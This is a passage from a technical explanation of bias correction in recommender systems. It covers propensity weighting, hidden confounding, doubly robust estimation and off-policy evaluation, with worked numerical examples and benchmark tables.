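| Gowalla | 2,304 | 0.0968 | 0.0985 | 0.1096 | 0.1161 |
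| Yelp | 1,410 | 0.0310 | 0.0306 | 0.0381 | 0.0435 |
| MovieLens-10M | 11,739 | 0.1202 | 0.0869 | 0.1122 | 0.1393 |
| Netflix | 8,763 | 0.1231 | 0.0870 | 0.1274 | 0.1539 |

Plain IPS made little difference on the first four datasets and reduced the score by 28% on MovieLens-10M and 29% on Netflix. Those two have by far the widest range of popularity. In MovieLens-10M, if propensity is proportional to popularity, a click on a film with one training click weighs 11,739 times as much as a click on the most popular film. Smoothing gave the best score on all six datasets. On the three datasets with results broken down by popularity, weighting made recommendations somewhat less accurate for popular items and much more accurate for rare ones.

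The test data favour this trade. For the first four datasets, the researchers selected held-out interactions so that every item appeared equally often, to imitate a service that shows items at random. But random exposure wouldn't produce equal numbers of clicks. If the service showed items A and B to the same number of random users, A would get two and a half times as many clicks because more people want it. Equalising the counts removes real differences in appeal along with differences in exposure, so a method can score better by correcting too much.

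## Estimating the chance of observation, and what errors in it do

Dividing each reaction by its propensity removes the bias only if the propensities are right. A service knows the exact propensities if its software chose items by a recorded random rule that used only recorded information. Suppose the software shows the top-scoring item 90% of the time and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all ten items in the catalogue. The top item then has a propensity of 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91, and each of the others has a propensity of 0.01. The service can log this probability each time it shows an item. If it also logs every user's response, including no response, then which reactions are missing depends only on recorded data and chance. The data are therefore missing at random (MAR), and dividing by the propensities removes the bias.

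### Why real logs seldom come with propensities

Many services always show the highest-scoring items, which makes every propensity 1 or 0. All the logged reactions then get the same weight, so weighting changes nothing. One page can also combine items from a recommender, an advertising system and human editors, and a service may run several versions of each at once. The developers of the YouTube recommender described earlier had to train a model to estimate its logging policy. With ratings, the propensity also depends on the user's decisions to watch the film and to rate it. No software sets those probabilities, so developers have to estimate them.

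Even when a service has recorded everything its recommender used, the next model's estimates can be biased if developers leave some of that information out. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in ordinary engineering work. Suppose half of a service's users are on phones and half are on televisions. Of the users who see a certain clip, 10% click it on a phone and 2% on a television. Because the old recommender took the device into account, 90% of the clip's displays were on phones, and its click rate in the log is 9.2%. A new model that ignores the device would learn this rate and rank the clip above one that 8% of all users would click, even though only 6% would click the first clip if everyone saw it.

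The developer can get the right figure by estimating the click rate for each device and averaging over all users, which gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. This requires a model that includes the device, which the developer was trying to avoid.

Merkov and colleagues simulated a recommender that retrained every day on the previous day's log. Dropping a feature that the previous day's policy had used lowered the click rate for one day. The rate then recovered because the next log came from a policy without that feature. In a simulated A/B test, versions with and without the feature both trained on the combined log, and the version without it had a lower click rate throughout the test. Training each version on its own log solved the problem but left each with less data. A company that shares logs between versions could therefore overestimate how much a new feature helps.

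### Naive Bayes with a small random sample

The naive Bayes method assumes that the chance of observing a rating depends only on its value. For a rating of v, Bayes' rule gives

P(observed | v) = P(v | observed) × P(observed) / P(v)

Both terms in the numerator come from the log. The denominator is the share of all possible ratings that have the value v. The developer estimates it from ratings of randomly chosen items. In the example of 1,000 users, 80% of the logged ratings are fives, the log contains 25% of all possible ratings, and half of all users would give a 5. This gives the correct propensity for a 5, 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.4.

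If the random sample had only 20 users and 12 of them gave a 5, the estimated propensities would be 0.33 for a 5 and 0.125 for a 1. The IPS estimate of the mean would be 3.4, which is also the mean of the 20 random ratings. For one item, these weights always reproduce the random sample's mean, so the logged ratings don't improve the estimate. The method is useful because developers apply the same five propensities to every item. On Yahoo! R3, about 2,700 random ratings were enough to set the weights for more than 300,000 logged ones.

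The method's weak point is its assumption that only the rating affects the propensity. If the service also plays popular songs more often, two five-star ratings can have very different propensities. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate a separate propensity for each combination of song and rating. Yahoo! R3 has 5,000 such combinations, almost twice the number of random ratings they used. They smooth the estimates by adding a constant to each count, so that combinations missing from the sample don't get impossible propensities.

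### Logistic regression on recorded features

A developer without random ratings can fit a logistic regression to the pattern of filled and blank cells:

p = σ(w · X + β_i + γ_u)

X is a list of recorded features of the user and the item, and w holds the weight of each feature. The offsets β_i and γ_u account for some items attracting more ratings and some users giving more, and σ converts the total to a probability.

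The rating doesn't appear in this formula, so the method works only if the features account for any link between ratings and missingness. If all 1,000 users in the example had the same recorded features, the regression would give each of them a propensity of 0.25. Every weight would be 4, and the estimate would be 4.2, the same as without weights.

Using features that partly separate the two groups removes part of the error. Suppose 80% of the people who would rate the item 5 are under 30, and 20% of those who would rate it 1 are. The log then contains ratings from 34% of the younger users and 16% of the older ones. Weighting by these propensities gives a mean of 3.88, which removes about a quarter of the error.

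### Item popularity as a stand-in for exposure

Click logs often lack useful features or random samples. Developers then commonly assume that an item's propensity is proportional to n^γ, where n is its number of clicks and γ is a constant they choose.

This is circular, because an item's clicks depend on how many people want it as well as how many see it. In the earlier example, item A would get 2.5 times as many clicks as item B if the service showed both to the same number of random users. Weighting with γ = 1 would erase this real difference in demand, and γ = 0.5 would shrink item A's lead to about 1.6 times. Onishi and colleagues argue that among items most people already know, differences in clicks probably reflect demand more than exposure, so their formula flattens the weights of popular items.

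Huang and colleagues compared several kinds of propensity on ratings of randomly chosen items. The table shows the mean squared error of matrix factorization when they trained every version the same way, alternating between updates to the user parameters and the item parameters.

| What the propensity depends on | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.834 | 1.204 |
| Item popularity | 1.906 | 1.192 |
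| Learned user and item factors | 1.714 | 1.164 |
| Rating value (naive Bayes) | 0.976 | 1.172 |
| Rating value and item | 0.963 | 1.102 |

Popularity weights made predictions worse than no correction on Yahoo! R3 and barely helped on Coat. The two methods that did best on Yahoo! R3 both used random ratings, which the others didn't have. On Coat, a variational autoencoder (a type of neural network) with no correction had an error of 1.139, lower than every version except the last. The prediction model can therefore matter as much as the propensities.

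### Propensities that change over time

An item's exposure can rise during a promotion and fall afterwards. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate propensity for each item and moment. The method works with sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. It uses the items a user chose and the times of those choices, but no record of what the service displayed.

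The researchers have to invent the missing exposures. For each logged choice, they assume that the user also saw a similar item and a popular item at the same time, and the same item at a slightly different time. A neural network learns to tell these assumed exposures and the real choices from randomly drawn pairs of items and times. Its score s serves as the propensity, and each logged choice gets the weight

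e^(−μ × gap) / max(s, ε)

The gap is the time since the user's previous choice, μ sets how quickly the weight falls as the gap grows, and ε prevents division by very small numbers. With μ = 0.5, a choice with a propensity of 0.2 has a weight of 5 at a gap of zero and about 3 at a gap of one time unit.

The researchers tested the method on four datasets of films, music and books. The table shows results for one recommender on a MovieLens dataset. The hit rate is the share of tests in which the user's next choice was among the top ten recommendations.

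| Version | Hit rate | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 0.495 | 0.308 |
| Full method | 0.556 | 0.342 |
| Full method without time information | 0.555 | 0.347 |
| Full method without propensity weights | 0.536 | 0.324 |
| Standard propensity weights | 0.531 | 0.287 |

Time information made almost no difference here, but it raised the hit rate by 1.3 percentage points with a different recommender. The tests used held-out choices from the same logs, so they measure how well the method predicts behaviour under the old pattern of exposure.

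The assumed exposures can also add exposure bias. The researchers use them as negative examples when training the recommender, so a similar item that the user never came across can count as one they saw and declined.

### What a wrong propensity does

If the true propensity is p and the developer uses p̂ instead, the average error of the IPS estimate is

(1/N) Σ r × (p / p̂ − 1)

Schnabel and colleagues prove a formula for how errors in propensities affect the estimate. A propensity that is too high lowers the estimate by at most the reaction's full contribution, while one that is too low can raise it without limit. The table applies different propensities to the 250 logged ratings in the 1,000-user example, where the true mean is 3.

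| Propensity used for a 5 | Propensity used for a 1 | IPS | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (correct) | 0.1 (correct) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.75 | 3.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 3.50 | 2.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.20 | 4.20 |

In the second row, each one-star rating gets a weight of 5 instead of 10, so the one-star ratings represent 250 users instead of 500 and the IPS estimate falls to 2.75. SNIPS divides by the sum of the weights, which is now 750. The five-star ratings make up two-thirds of that sum, so the SNIPS estimate rises to 3.67. When both propensities are twice their true values, the IPS estimate is half of what it should be, but the SNIPS estimate is correct because it depends only on the ratios between propensities.

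A developer can catch some of these errors by adding up the weights, which should come to about 1,000. The weights in the second, third and fourth rows add up to 750, 1,500 and 500. In the last row they add up to exactly 1,000, even though the estimate is no better than an unweighted average.

### How robust is weighting to bad estimates?

Schnabel and colleagues used the filled-in MovieLens table described earlier, where they knew every rating, to test the effect of poor propensities. They estimated the propensities with naive Bayes and made them steadily worse by shrinking the random sample. IPS and SNIPS never did worse than the unweighted estimate, and weighted matrix factorization still beat the unweighted version when the propensities were very poor.

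Estimated propensities sometimes gave more accurate results than the true ones. In the 1,000-user example, suppose 60 dislikers happen to reach the log instead of 50. With the true propensity of 0.1, they count as 600 people, and the estimated mean is 3.1. If the developer knows that half of all users would give a 1, naive Bayes estimates the propensity as 60/500 = 0.12, so the 60 dislikers count as 500 people and the estimated mean is exactly 3.

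However, shrinking the sample only adds random error. In this simulation, the chance of observing a rating depended only on its value, as naive Bayes assumes, so the test didn't cover propensity models that leave out an important factor. In a simulation based on KuaiRec, Huang and colleagues varied what the propensities depended on. Methods that accounted for only the item or only the rating worked when that factor was dominant and did poorly when the other also mattered.

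### Hidden confounders

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that affects both whether a user sees an item and how they react to it. Schnabel and colleagues give the example of a friend's recommendation, which a log may not record. Suppose 500 of 1,000 users have a friend who recommends a film to them. All 500 would rate it 5, and 40% of them watch and rate it. The other 500 would all rate it 1, and 10% of them watch and rate it. The log contains 200 fives, 50 ones and 750 blanks.

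Another group of 1,000 users could produce the same log without a hidden confounder:

| | Friends' recommendations matter | No hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Users who would rate the film 5 | 500 | 800 |
| Users who would rate it 1 | 500 | 200 |
| Chance of observing a 5 | 40% | 25% |
| Chance of observing a 1 | 10% | 25% |
| Log | 200 fives, 50 ones | 200 fives, 50 ones |
| True mean | 3.0 | 4.2 |

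If the recorded features are the same for everyone, a propensity of 0.25 fits the log perfectly in both cases. The resulting estimate of the mean is correct in the second case but off by 1.2 in the first. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because both cases would keep producing the same proportions.

Logistic regression and popularity weights therefore assume unconfoundedness, which means that among user-item pairs with the same recorded features, the chance of observing a reaction doesn't depend on what the reaction would be. *Real Effect or Bias?* (2023), a guide to checking the robustness of real-world evidence, calls this assumption critical but unverifiable.

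Merkov and colleagues argue that recommender developers can avoid the problem, because a service has access to everything that led to its recommendations. This argument works well for systems that control everything a user sees, such as advertising, but it doesn't cover the friend's recommendation in this example, which the service had no record of.

### Bounding the strength of a hidden confounder

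A developer who can't measure a hidden confounder can assume a limit on its strength. The usual limit applies to the odds of observation, p / (1 − p). If the hidden factor can multiply or divide these odds by at most Γ, the correct weight for a reaction with an estimated propensity p lies between

1 + (1/p − 1) / Γ and 1 + (1/p − 1) × Γ

In the film example, the estimated propensity is 0.25. With Γ = 3, each weight can be from 2 to 10. If the weights must also add up to 1,000, the mean rating lies between 3.0 and 4.6, a range that includes the true value in both columns of the table. With Γ = 2, the range is 3.6 to 4.5. This excludes 3.0, because friends' recommendations have a stronger effect than the developer allowed for.

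Developers can't estimate Γ from the log, so they need some other basis for choosing it. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) uses the strongest recorded confounder, total device usage, as a benchmark for how strong an unrecorded one might be. This is a reasonable starting point, but an unrecorded confounder could be stronger.

To train a recommender with these bounds, the developer minimizes the largest loss that any allowed set of weights could produce. With plain IPS, the largest loss comes from setting every weight to its upper limit, because prediction errors can't be negative. With Γ = 3, the weight for a propensity of 0.5 rises from 2 to 4, and the weight for a propensity of 0.1 rises from 10 to 28. Training for the worst case therefore gives rarely observed reactions even more influence.

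### PUID

The Robust Deconfounder, an earlier method of this type, uses one Γ for all user-item pairs. Li (2026), in *PUID*, argues that hidden confounding should be weaker where the service has more complete information, and calculates a separate Γ for each pair:

Γ = α × [H(O) − H(O | user features)] + β × [H(O | user features) − H(O | user and item features)]

H(O) is the entropy of observation, which measures how uncertain it is whether a pair's reaction is in the log. Each bracket measures how much the features reduce that uncertainty, and α and β are constants that the developer tunes.

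PUID replaces the assumption of no hidden confounding with the assumption that recorded features indicate how strong the hidden confounding is. But Li gives two conflicting versions of this assumption. In one, features that predict observation well leave little room for a hidden confounder. In the other, hidden factors carry information in proportion to the recorded features. The formula follows the second, so features that predict observation better give a larger Γ and wider bounds. If the features provide no information, the formula as written gives Γ = 0, but the bounds make sense only when Γ is at least 1.

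Li tested the second version by hiding some features in a MovieLens dataset and comparing the information in the recorded features with that in the hidden ones. The ratio between the two was positive in all 16 settings, but this is weak evidence because such information can't be negative. For user features the ratio ranged from 0.12 to 33.42, so the two amounts were far from proportional.

With IPS, PUID scored higher than both plain weighting and a single Γ on the three main datasets. The table shows how well each method separates each user's liked items from disliked ones, averaged over users. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

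| Method | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.661 | 0.587 | 0.678 |
| IPS | 0.663 | 0.593 | 0.745 |
| IPS with one Γ for all pairs | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.757 |
| IPS with PUID | 0.676 | 0.614 | 0.766 |

On Yahoo! R3 and KuaiRec, most of the improvement over plain IPS came from using bounds at all, and separate bounds for each pair added less than 0.01. A variant of the single-Γ method, which measures its errors relative to those of an already trained model, scored slightly higher than PUID on Coat (0.679) and KuaiRec (0.768), but not on Yahoo! R3. For Coat and Yahoo! R3, Li derived the features from matrix factorization rather than from information about users and items, so it's hard to see how the bounds on those datasets could reflect how complete the user profiles are.

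Li also tried to vary the strength of hidden confounding by removing 10% to 80% of the training data at random. Random removal shrinks the dataset without adding a confounder, so this test mainly shows how the methods perform with less data. On Coat with 80% removed, PUID scored slightly lower than the single bound (0.625 against 0.627).

### Random samples, proxies and instruments

Even a small random sample can distinguish the two groups of film viewers. Of 40 randomly chosen people who agreed to watch and rate the film, about 20 would give it a 5 if they came from the first group, and about 32 if they came from the second. Li describes several methods that use random ratings to set propensity weights or adjust a model trained on the ordinary log. Collecting these ratings means showing people items they may not want, so the samples are usually small and the estimates noisy.

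Another approach uses proxies, recorded variables that carry information about the hidden factor, as the price of a user's phone might for income. The Deconfounder method builds a substitute for the hidden factor from the set of items each user has been exposed to, then treats it as a recorded feature. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (2023) gives an example with yes-or-no variables in which exposures uniquely determine the substitute, but the method still can't identify how users would react, because knowing how a hidden factor affects exposure doesn't show how it affects opinions.

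An instrumental variable changes exposure but affects the reaction only through exposure. If a service randomly chooses whose home page carries a banner for the film, the choice is unrelated to friends or taste. Comparing people with and without the banner then gives evidence about the viewers it brought in. The developer has to assume that the banner doesn't change anyone's opinion of the film, for example by raising expectations.

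### Control functions

Control functions are a related technique from econometrics. Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2025) use one in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* to separate an item's relevance from the effect of its position in a list, without estimating propensities.

One method first trains a model to predict each item's past position from its recorded features. The residual e is the actual position minus the predicted one. If the model predicts fifth place and the item appeared in second, e is −3. This difference comes from influences that the features don't capture, such as randomization or personalization.

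They then train the click model on the features x plus an extra term for each feature:

(x − x̄) × e

where x̄ is the feature's average in that list. If an item's feature value is 0.8 and the average is 0.5, the extra term is 0.3 × (−3) = −0.9. These terms are meant to absorb the effect of position, so that the click model can learn the effect of the features themselves.

Adding the residual isn't enough on its own, because the researchers calculated it from the position and features, and it contains no other information. The method also needs the size of the unexplained differences to vary with the features, as it would if past rankings were less predictable for new items than for established ones. The researchers found such variation in common benchmark datasets. A developer can check this condition in the log, which isn't possible for unconfoundedness, but it is only one of several that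 the method requires.

*Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (Islam, 2026) reports that the method ranked items better than existing corrections for position bias on three benchmark datasets and a large industrial one, and that it remained effective when clicks were noisy and when the old ranking rule was deterministic. The first step needs a past position for every item, so the method can correct for where an item appeared in a list but not for its absence from the list.

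## Combining weighting with predicted reactions

IPS leaves out the blanks and relies entirely on its propensities. A developer can instead fill each blank with a predicted reaction, or combine predictions with propensities so that each can make up for errors in the other.

### Imputation alone

An imputation model predicts the reactions that are missing from the log. The developer keeps the logged reactions, fills each blank with a prediction m, and averages over all N pairs:

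Imputation estimate = (1/N) Σ [O × r + (1 − O) × m]

As before, r is a pair's reaction and O is 1 if it is in the log. The estimate needs no propensities, but it inherits the imputation model's mistakes. If p is the true propensity, the average error is

(1/N) Σ (1 − p) × (m − r)

Most user-item pairs in a recommender log have a propensity close to zero, so nearly all of the model's error on them ends up in the estimate.

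In the example of 1,000 users, a model trained on the 250 logged ratings, with no features to separate the two groups, would predict 4.2 for every blank. The estimate would then be 4.2, the same as if the developer had ignored the blanks. Even filling the blanks with the true overall mean of 3 would give an estimate of 3.3, because the true mean for the 750 users without a logged rating is 2.6.

### The doubly robust estimator

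The doubly robust (DR) estimator starts from a prediction for every pair and uses the logged reactions to correct it:

DR estimate = (1/N) Σ [m + O × (r − m) / p̂]

Here p̂ is the estimated propensity. A blank contributes only its prediction. For a logged reaction, the prediction's error is known, so the reaction also contributes that error, divided by p̂ to account for similar errors on the blanks.

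The expected value of O is p, so the expected estimate minus the true mean is

(1/N) Σ [m + (p / p̂) × (r − m) − r]

= (1/N) Σ (m − r) × (1 − p / p̂)

Each term in the bias is the prediction's error multiplied by a measure of the propensity's error. If all the predictions or all the propensities are correct, every term is zero and the estimate is unbiased.

The table applies this to the 1,000 users, whose true mean rating is 3. It always uses the correct propensity of 0.4 for a 5. The correct propensity for a 1 is 0.1.

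| Predicted ratings | Propensity used for a 1 | Imputation alone | IPS | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 for everyone | 0.1 | 4.20 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| All correct | 0.2 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| 4.2 for everyone | 0.2 | 4.20 | 2.75 | 3.80 |
| 4.6 for the fives, 1.4 for the ones | 0.2 | 3.06 | 2.75 | 3.10 |

In the first row, the 200 logged fives add 200 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 400 to the total and the 50 ones subtract 50 × 3.2 / 0.1 = 1,600. The correction is −1,200 / 1,000 = −1.2, which lowers the estimate from 4.2 to 3.0. In the third row, the ones subtract only 800, so the estimate falls only to 3.8.

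The proof treats the predictions as fixed, but developers usually train the imputation model on the same log. A model flexible enough to reproduce every logged reaction would have no errors on the log to correct, so the DR estimate would equal the estimate from imputation alone.

Imputation can also be more robust than its formula suggests. *Imputation is all you need* (2026), which concerns the average effect of a treatment, shows that the bias of imputation can be written as a product of two errors, one in approximating the outcome and one in approximating the inverse propensity. Ordinary least squares, for example, leaves errors on the logged reactions that are uncorrelated with every feature in the model. If some combination of those features equals 1/p, the weighted correction adds up to zero, so including it does not change the estimate. The features must still account for which reactions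 were logged.

### When both parts are wrong

In the third row of the table, DR is off by 0.8 and IPS by only 0.25. IPS is the same formula with every prediction set to zero, and for people who would rate the item 1, zero is a better guess than 4.2. With a wrong propensity, DR has a smaller error than IPS on a given pair only if the prediction lies between zero and twice the true reaction. The fourth row meets this condition, and its DR estimate is much closer to the truth than its IPS estimate.

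Double robustness therefore protects against only one bad model. The two models also tend to fail together, because they usually rely on the same recorded features. If no feature separates the two groups of users, the imputation model predicts 4.2 for everyone and a logistic regression gives everyone a propensity of 0.25. The corrections from the fives and the ones then cancel, and the DR estimate is 4.2. Li proves in *PUID* that DR is biased when there is a hidden confounder, as here, even if both models are as accurate as the recorded features allow.

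Some statisticians recommended DR methods for routine use because they give an analyst two chances to be nearly right. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested these methods on simulated surveys in which half the people didn't respond. The true mean was 210, but the mean among respondents was 200. The analyst saw only distorted versions of the four variables that determined the answers and the chance of responding. Both models were therefore wrong, but they looked sound. In one sample, for example, the regression explained 81% of the variation in the answers. Many of the DR methods beat simple propensity weighting, but none beat predicting the missing answers with the regression alone. Kang and Schafer concluded that, at least in some settings, using two wrong models is no better than using one.

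Small propensities make this worse. In *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, Yang, Thomas and Li (2026) varied the overlap between compared groups, meaning the similarity of their recorded characteristics. When overlap was poor, DR generally amplified the harm from extreme weights and was often worse than either weighting or outcome modelling alone. The quality of the outcome model mattered more than that of the propensity model, especially when overlap was poor. These were simulations of treatment comparisons, but recommender logs, where almost every cell is blank, probably have worse overlap than most medical data.

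DR did better in a test reported in *Enhanced Doubly Robust Learning for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Estimation* (2021). Guo, Zou and colleagues filled in a MovieLens table so they knew every reaction, then deliberately made the propensities inaccurate. Across five flawed predictors, DR's estimate of the average prediction error was off by 0.8% to 5.5%, compared with 1.2% to 8.9% for IPS. Imputation alone, using the same predicted reaction for every pair, was off by 6% to 62%. However, the lowest true propensity in this test was about 6%, far higher than in most real logs.

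### Joint learning

To train a recommender, developers apply the DR formula to prediction errors instead of ratings. If e is the recommender's error on a pair and ê is the imputed error, they minimize

(1/N) Σ [ê + O × (e − ê) / p̂]

The imputed errors have to change during training. Suppose a developer assumes that a missing rating is 4.5. If the recommender predicts 2.3, the imputed absolute error is 2.2. If a training step then raises the prediction to 3, the imputed error should fall to 1.5.

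In *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019), Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore train two models in turn:

1. The imputation model learns to predict the recommender's current errors. It minimizes Σ (ê − e)² / p̂ over the logged ratings, where the true errors are known.
2. The recommender adjusts its predictions to reduce the DR estimate of its average error, using the new imputed errors for the blanks.

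The table shows results for matrix factorization on ratings of randomly chosen items.

| Method | Mean squared error, Coat | Mean squared error, Yahoo! R3 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.257 | 1.891 |
| IPS | 1.093 | 0.989 |
| Joint learning without DR | 1.136 | 1.256 |
| Joint learning with DR | 0.990 | 0.966 |

Joint learning with DR had 9% less error than IPS on Coat but only 2% less on Yahoo! R3, where weighting had already removed almost half of the original error. Mean absolute error on Yahoo! R3 fell by more, from 0.810 to 0.747 stars.

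Which version did better also depended on the type of test data. On held-out ratings from two ordinary logs, joint learning without DR had the lower squared error (0.868 against 0.871 on Amazon data, and 0.767 against 0.782 on film data). When Wang and colleagues weighted those test ratings with SNIPS, the DR version did better on both.

### Choosing predictions that reduce the variance

Even with correct propensities, poor predictions can make DR less precise than IPS. If observations are independent, its variance is

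(1/N²) Σ (r − m)² × p(1 − p) / p̂²

For the 1,000 users, imputing 4.2 for everyone gives a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.15 for IPS. Guo and colleagues therefore train the imputation model to minimize this variance. Their method, MRDR, changes the weight of each logged reaction in the imputation model's training from 1/p̂ to

(1 − p̂) / p̂²

In the example, a logged rating of five has a weight of 3.75 instead of 2.5, and a logged rating of one has a weight of 90 instead of 10. The table shows the results when the imputation model can learn only a single rating for everyone.

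| Weight when training the imputation model | Predicted rating | Standard deviation of DR |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.20 | 0.22 |
| 1/p̂ | 3.00 | 0.14 |
| (1 − p̂) / p̂² | 1.57 | 0.10 |

All three DR estimates average 3. The best single prediction, 1.57, is well below the mean because most of the variance comes from the people who would rate the item 1. The additive correction to IPS described earlier, with its constant b, is the same as DR with a prediction of b for everyone.

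Weights as large as 90 can make the imputation model itself unstable. To limit this instability, Guo and colleagues give the imputation model the same structure as the recommender and copy the recommender's parameters into it before each round of imputation training. The imputation model predicts reactions, and they calculate the imputed errors from those predictions.

They designed the method to predict whether someone who clicks an item will buy it. They had no purchase data with random exposure, so they treated any rating in Coat and Yahoo! R3 as a click and a rating of 4 or 5 as a purchase. The table shows DCG for the top four items.

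| Method | Coat | Yahoo! R3 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.943 | 0.747 |
| IPS | 0.955 | 0.752 |
| Earlier joint learning with DR | 0.927 | 0.727 |
| New training scheme, old weights | 0.981 | 0.746 |
| New training scheme, new weights | 0.991 | 0.755 |

The earlier joint learning method, which had beaten IPS at predicting ratings, did worse here than using no correction. Guo and colleagues suggest that it may not suit purchase prediction because it was designed for ratings. Most of MRDR's improvement over joint learning came from the new training scheme, and the weights added about 1% on each dataset. On Yahoo! R3, the complete method beat plain IPS by only 0.4%.

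### Keeping estimates stable with tiny propensities

If the propensity for a rating of 1 is 0.001, each logged dislike can lower the DR estimate by 3.2 points. With 4.2 imputed for everyone and the usual 200 fives in the log, the estimate is 4.6 with no dislikes, 1.4 with one, and −1.8 with two. About 9% of logs would contain at least two dislikes, making the estimated average rating negative on a scale that starts at 1.

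Li, Zheng and Wu (2022), in *StableDR*, avoid such results by using the imputed errors to adjust the propensities instead of adding them to the estimate. They first calculate the average imputed error over all pairs, Ē. They then train the propensity model to satisfy

Σ (O / p̂) × (ê − Ē) = 0

Adjusting the propensities makes the weighted average of the imputed errors in the log equal their average over all user-item pairs. SNIPS then uses the adjusted propensities. Its estimate can't fall outside the range of the errors in the log because it is a weighted average of them.

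The same steps work with ratings. Suppose the imputed ratings for the 1,000 users are all correct, so their average is 3, and the developer uses 0.4 as the propensity for a 5. If q is the propensity for a 1, the condition becomes

(200 / 0.4) × (5 − 3) + (50 / q) × (1 − 3) = 0

The solution is q = 0.1, the correct value, even if the developer started with 0.2. SNIPS then gives 3.0 instead of 3.67. If the propensities are right from the start, the condition holds approximately in a large log, whatever the imputed values are. The method is therefore doubly robust, but only for large logs.

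If the developer imputes 4.2 for everyone, the condition holds for any propensities, so it can't correct them. With a propensity of 0.2 for a rating of 1, the estimate stays at 3.67, slightly better than the 3.8 from ordinary DR. A log with no dislikes is a harder problem because no positive propensities can satisfy the condition, even with perfect imputation, and SNIPS still gives 5.

In the full method, training cycles through the imputation model, the propensity model and the recommender. The table shows how often a recommender scores a liked item above a disliked one, so random scoring would again give 0.5. The neural model is neural collaborative filtering, which uses a neural network to combine the numbers that represent the user and the item.

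| Method | Coat, matrix factorization | Coat, neural model | Yahoo! R3, matrix factorization | Yahoo! R3, neural model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.706 | 0.767 | 0.672 | 0.678 |
| SNIPS | 0.707 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.690 |
| Joint learning with DR | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.686 | 0.682 |
| StableDR | 0.751 | 0.771 | 0.695 | 0.691 |

StableDR clearly helped matrix factorization, but with the neural model it performed almost the same as SNIPS, which needs no imputation model. On Coat, switching to the neural model without any correction helped more than adding StableDR to matrix factorization.

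### Discarding unreliable imputations

Song, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CDR*, measured how often an imputed error is further from the true error than zero would be. They call such imputations poisonous. For example, if the true error is 0.2 and the model imputes 0.5, the imputation is off by 0.3, while zero would be off by only 0.2. They trained four DR methods on the ordinary data in Coat, Yahoo! R3 and KuaiRand, then checked the imputed errors against reactions to random items. Between 36% and 48% of the imputations were poisonous.

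Developers can't identify these cases during training because they don't know the true errors on the blanks. CDR instead discards imputations that look unreliable. It runs the imputation model ten times for each pair, each time leaving out a random half of the numbers that describe the user and the item. It keeps the imputed error only if the standard deviation of the ten results, divided by their mean, is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1, CDR would keep an imputation with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 (a ratio of 0.33), but discard one with a mean of 0.1 and the same standard deviation (a ratio of 2). When CDR discards a pair's imputation, the formula for that pair reduces to IPS.

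The table uses the same liked-against-disliked score as before, along with the running time on KuaiRand.

| Method | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRand | Seconds on KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.543 | 834 |
| IPS | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.545 | 1,034 |
| Imputation alone | 0.723 | 0.684 | 0.546 | 5,018 |
| Joint learning with DR | 0.729 | 0.683 | 0.549 | 6,390 |
| Joint learning with DR and CDR | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.554 | 6,893 |

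CDR reduced the share of poisonous imputations and improved all four methods that Song and colleagues added it to. The gain was largest on Coat, the smallest dataset. On KuaiRand, every method scored only slightly above chance, and the full method took about eight times as long as uncorrected training. Imputation alone, which has no propensity correction, beat IPS on all three datasets.

The filter measures how much the imputation model's outputs vary, not how wrong they are. A model trained on almost no dislikes may consistently impute small errors for items that users would dislike, and those imputations would pass the filter. The theory behind CDR rules this out by assuming that the imputed errors have roughly the same distribution as the true ones. The researchers also used a tenth of the random-item data to choose their settings, so a service without such data would have to set the threshold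 some other way.

### Users and items outside the training data

The proof of double robustness covers the average over the user-item pairs in the developer's table. A service also has to make predictions for pairs outside it, such as those involving new users. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Extraneous Sampling Bias with Data Missing-Not-At-Random*, study the case where the training and test pairs differ but come from the same overall distribution of features and ratings. They show that the earlier DR estimator is then biased even if its imputed errors and propensities are all correct. Their alternative, SuperDR, estimates the average error for the wider population the pairs come from. They also extend joint learning to train with it.

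## Correcting a system that learns which items to show

The corrections described so far estimate how users would react to each item, or how far a model's predictions are from those reactions. But a service shows each person only a few items, and most of a model's average error comes from items the service would never show. A developer can instead estimate the reward, such as clicks or minutes of watching, that a new policy for choosing items would produce. Researchers call this the target policy, to distinguish it from the logging policy.

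### Estimating the value of a new policy

The value of a target policy π is the average reward it would earn:

V(π) = average over users of Σ π(a | x) × r(a, x), summed over all items a

Here x is what the service knows about the user, π(a | x) is the probability that the policy shows them item a, and r(a, x) is the expected reward. The developer can't simply average the logged rewards, because the logging policy β chose items with different probabilities. But multiplying and dividing each term by β(a | x) gives

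Σ π × r = Σ β × (π / β) × r

The right-hand side is an average over items that the logging policy chose, so the developer can estimate it from n logged displays:

Estimated value = (1/n) Σ (π / β) × r

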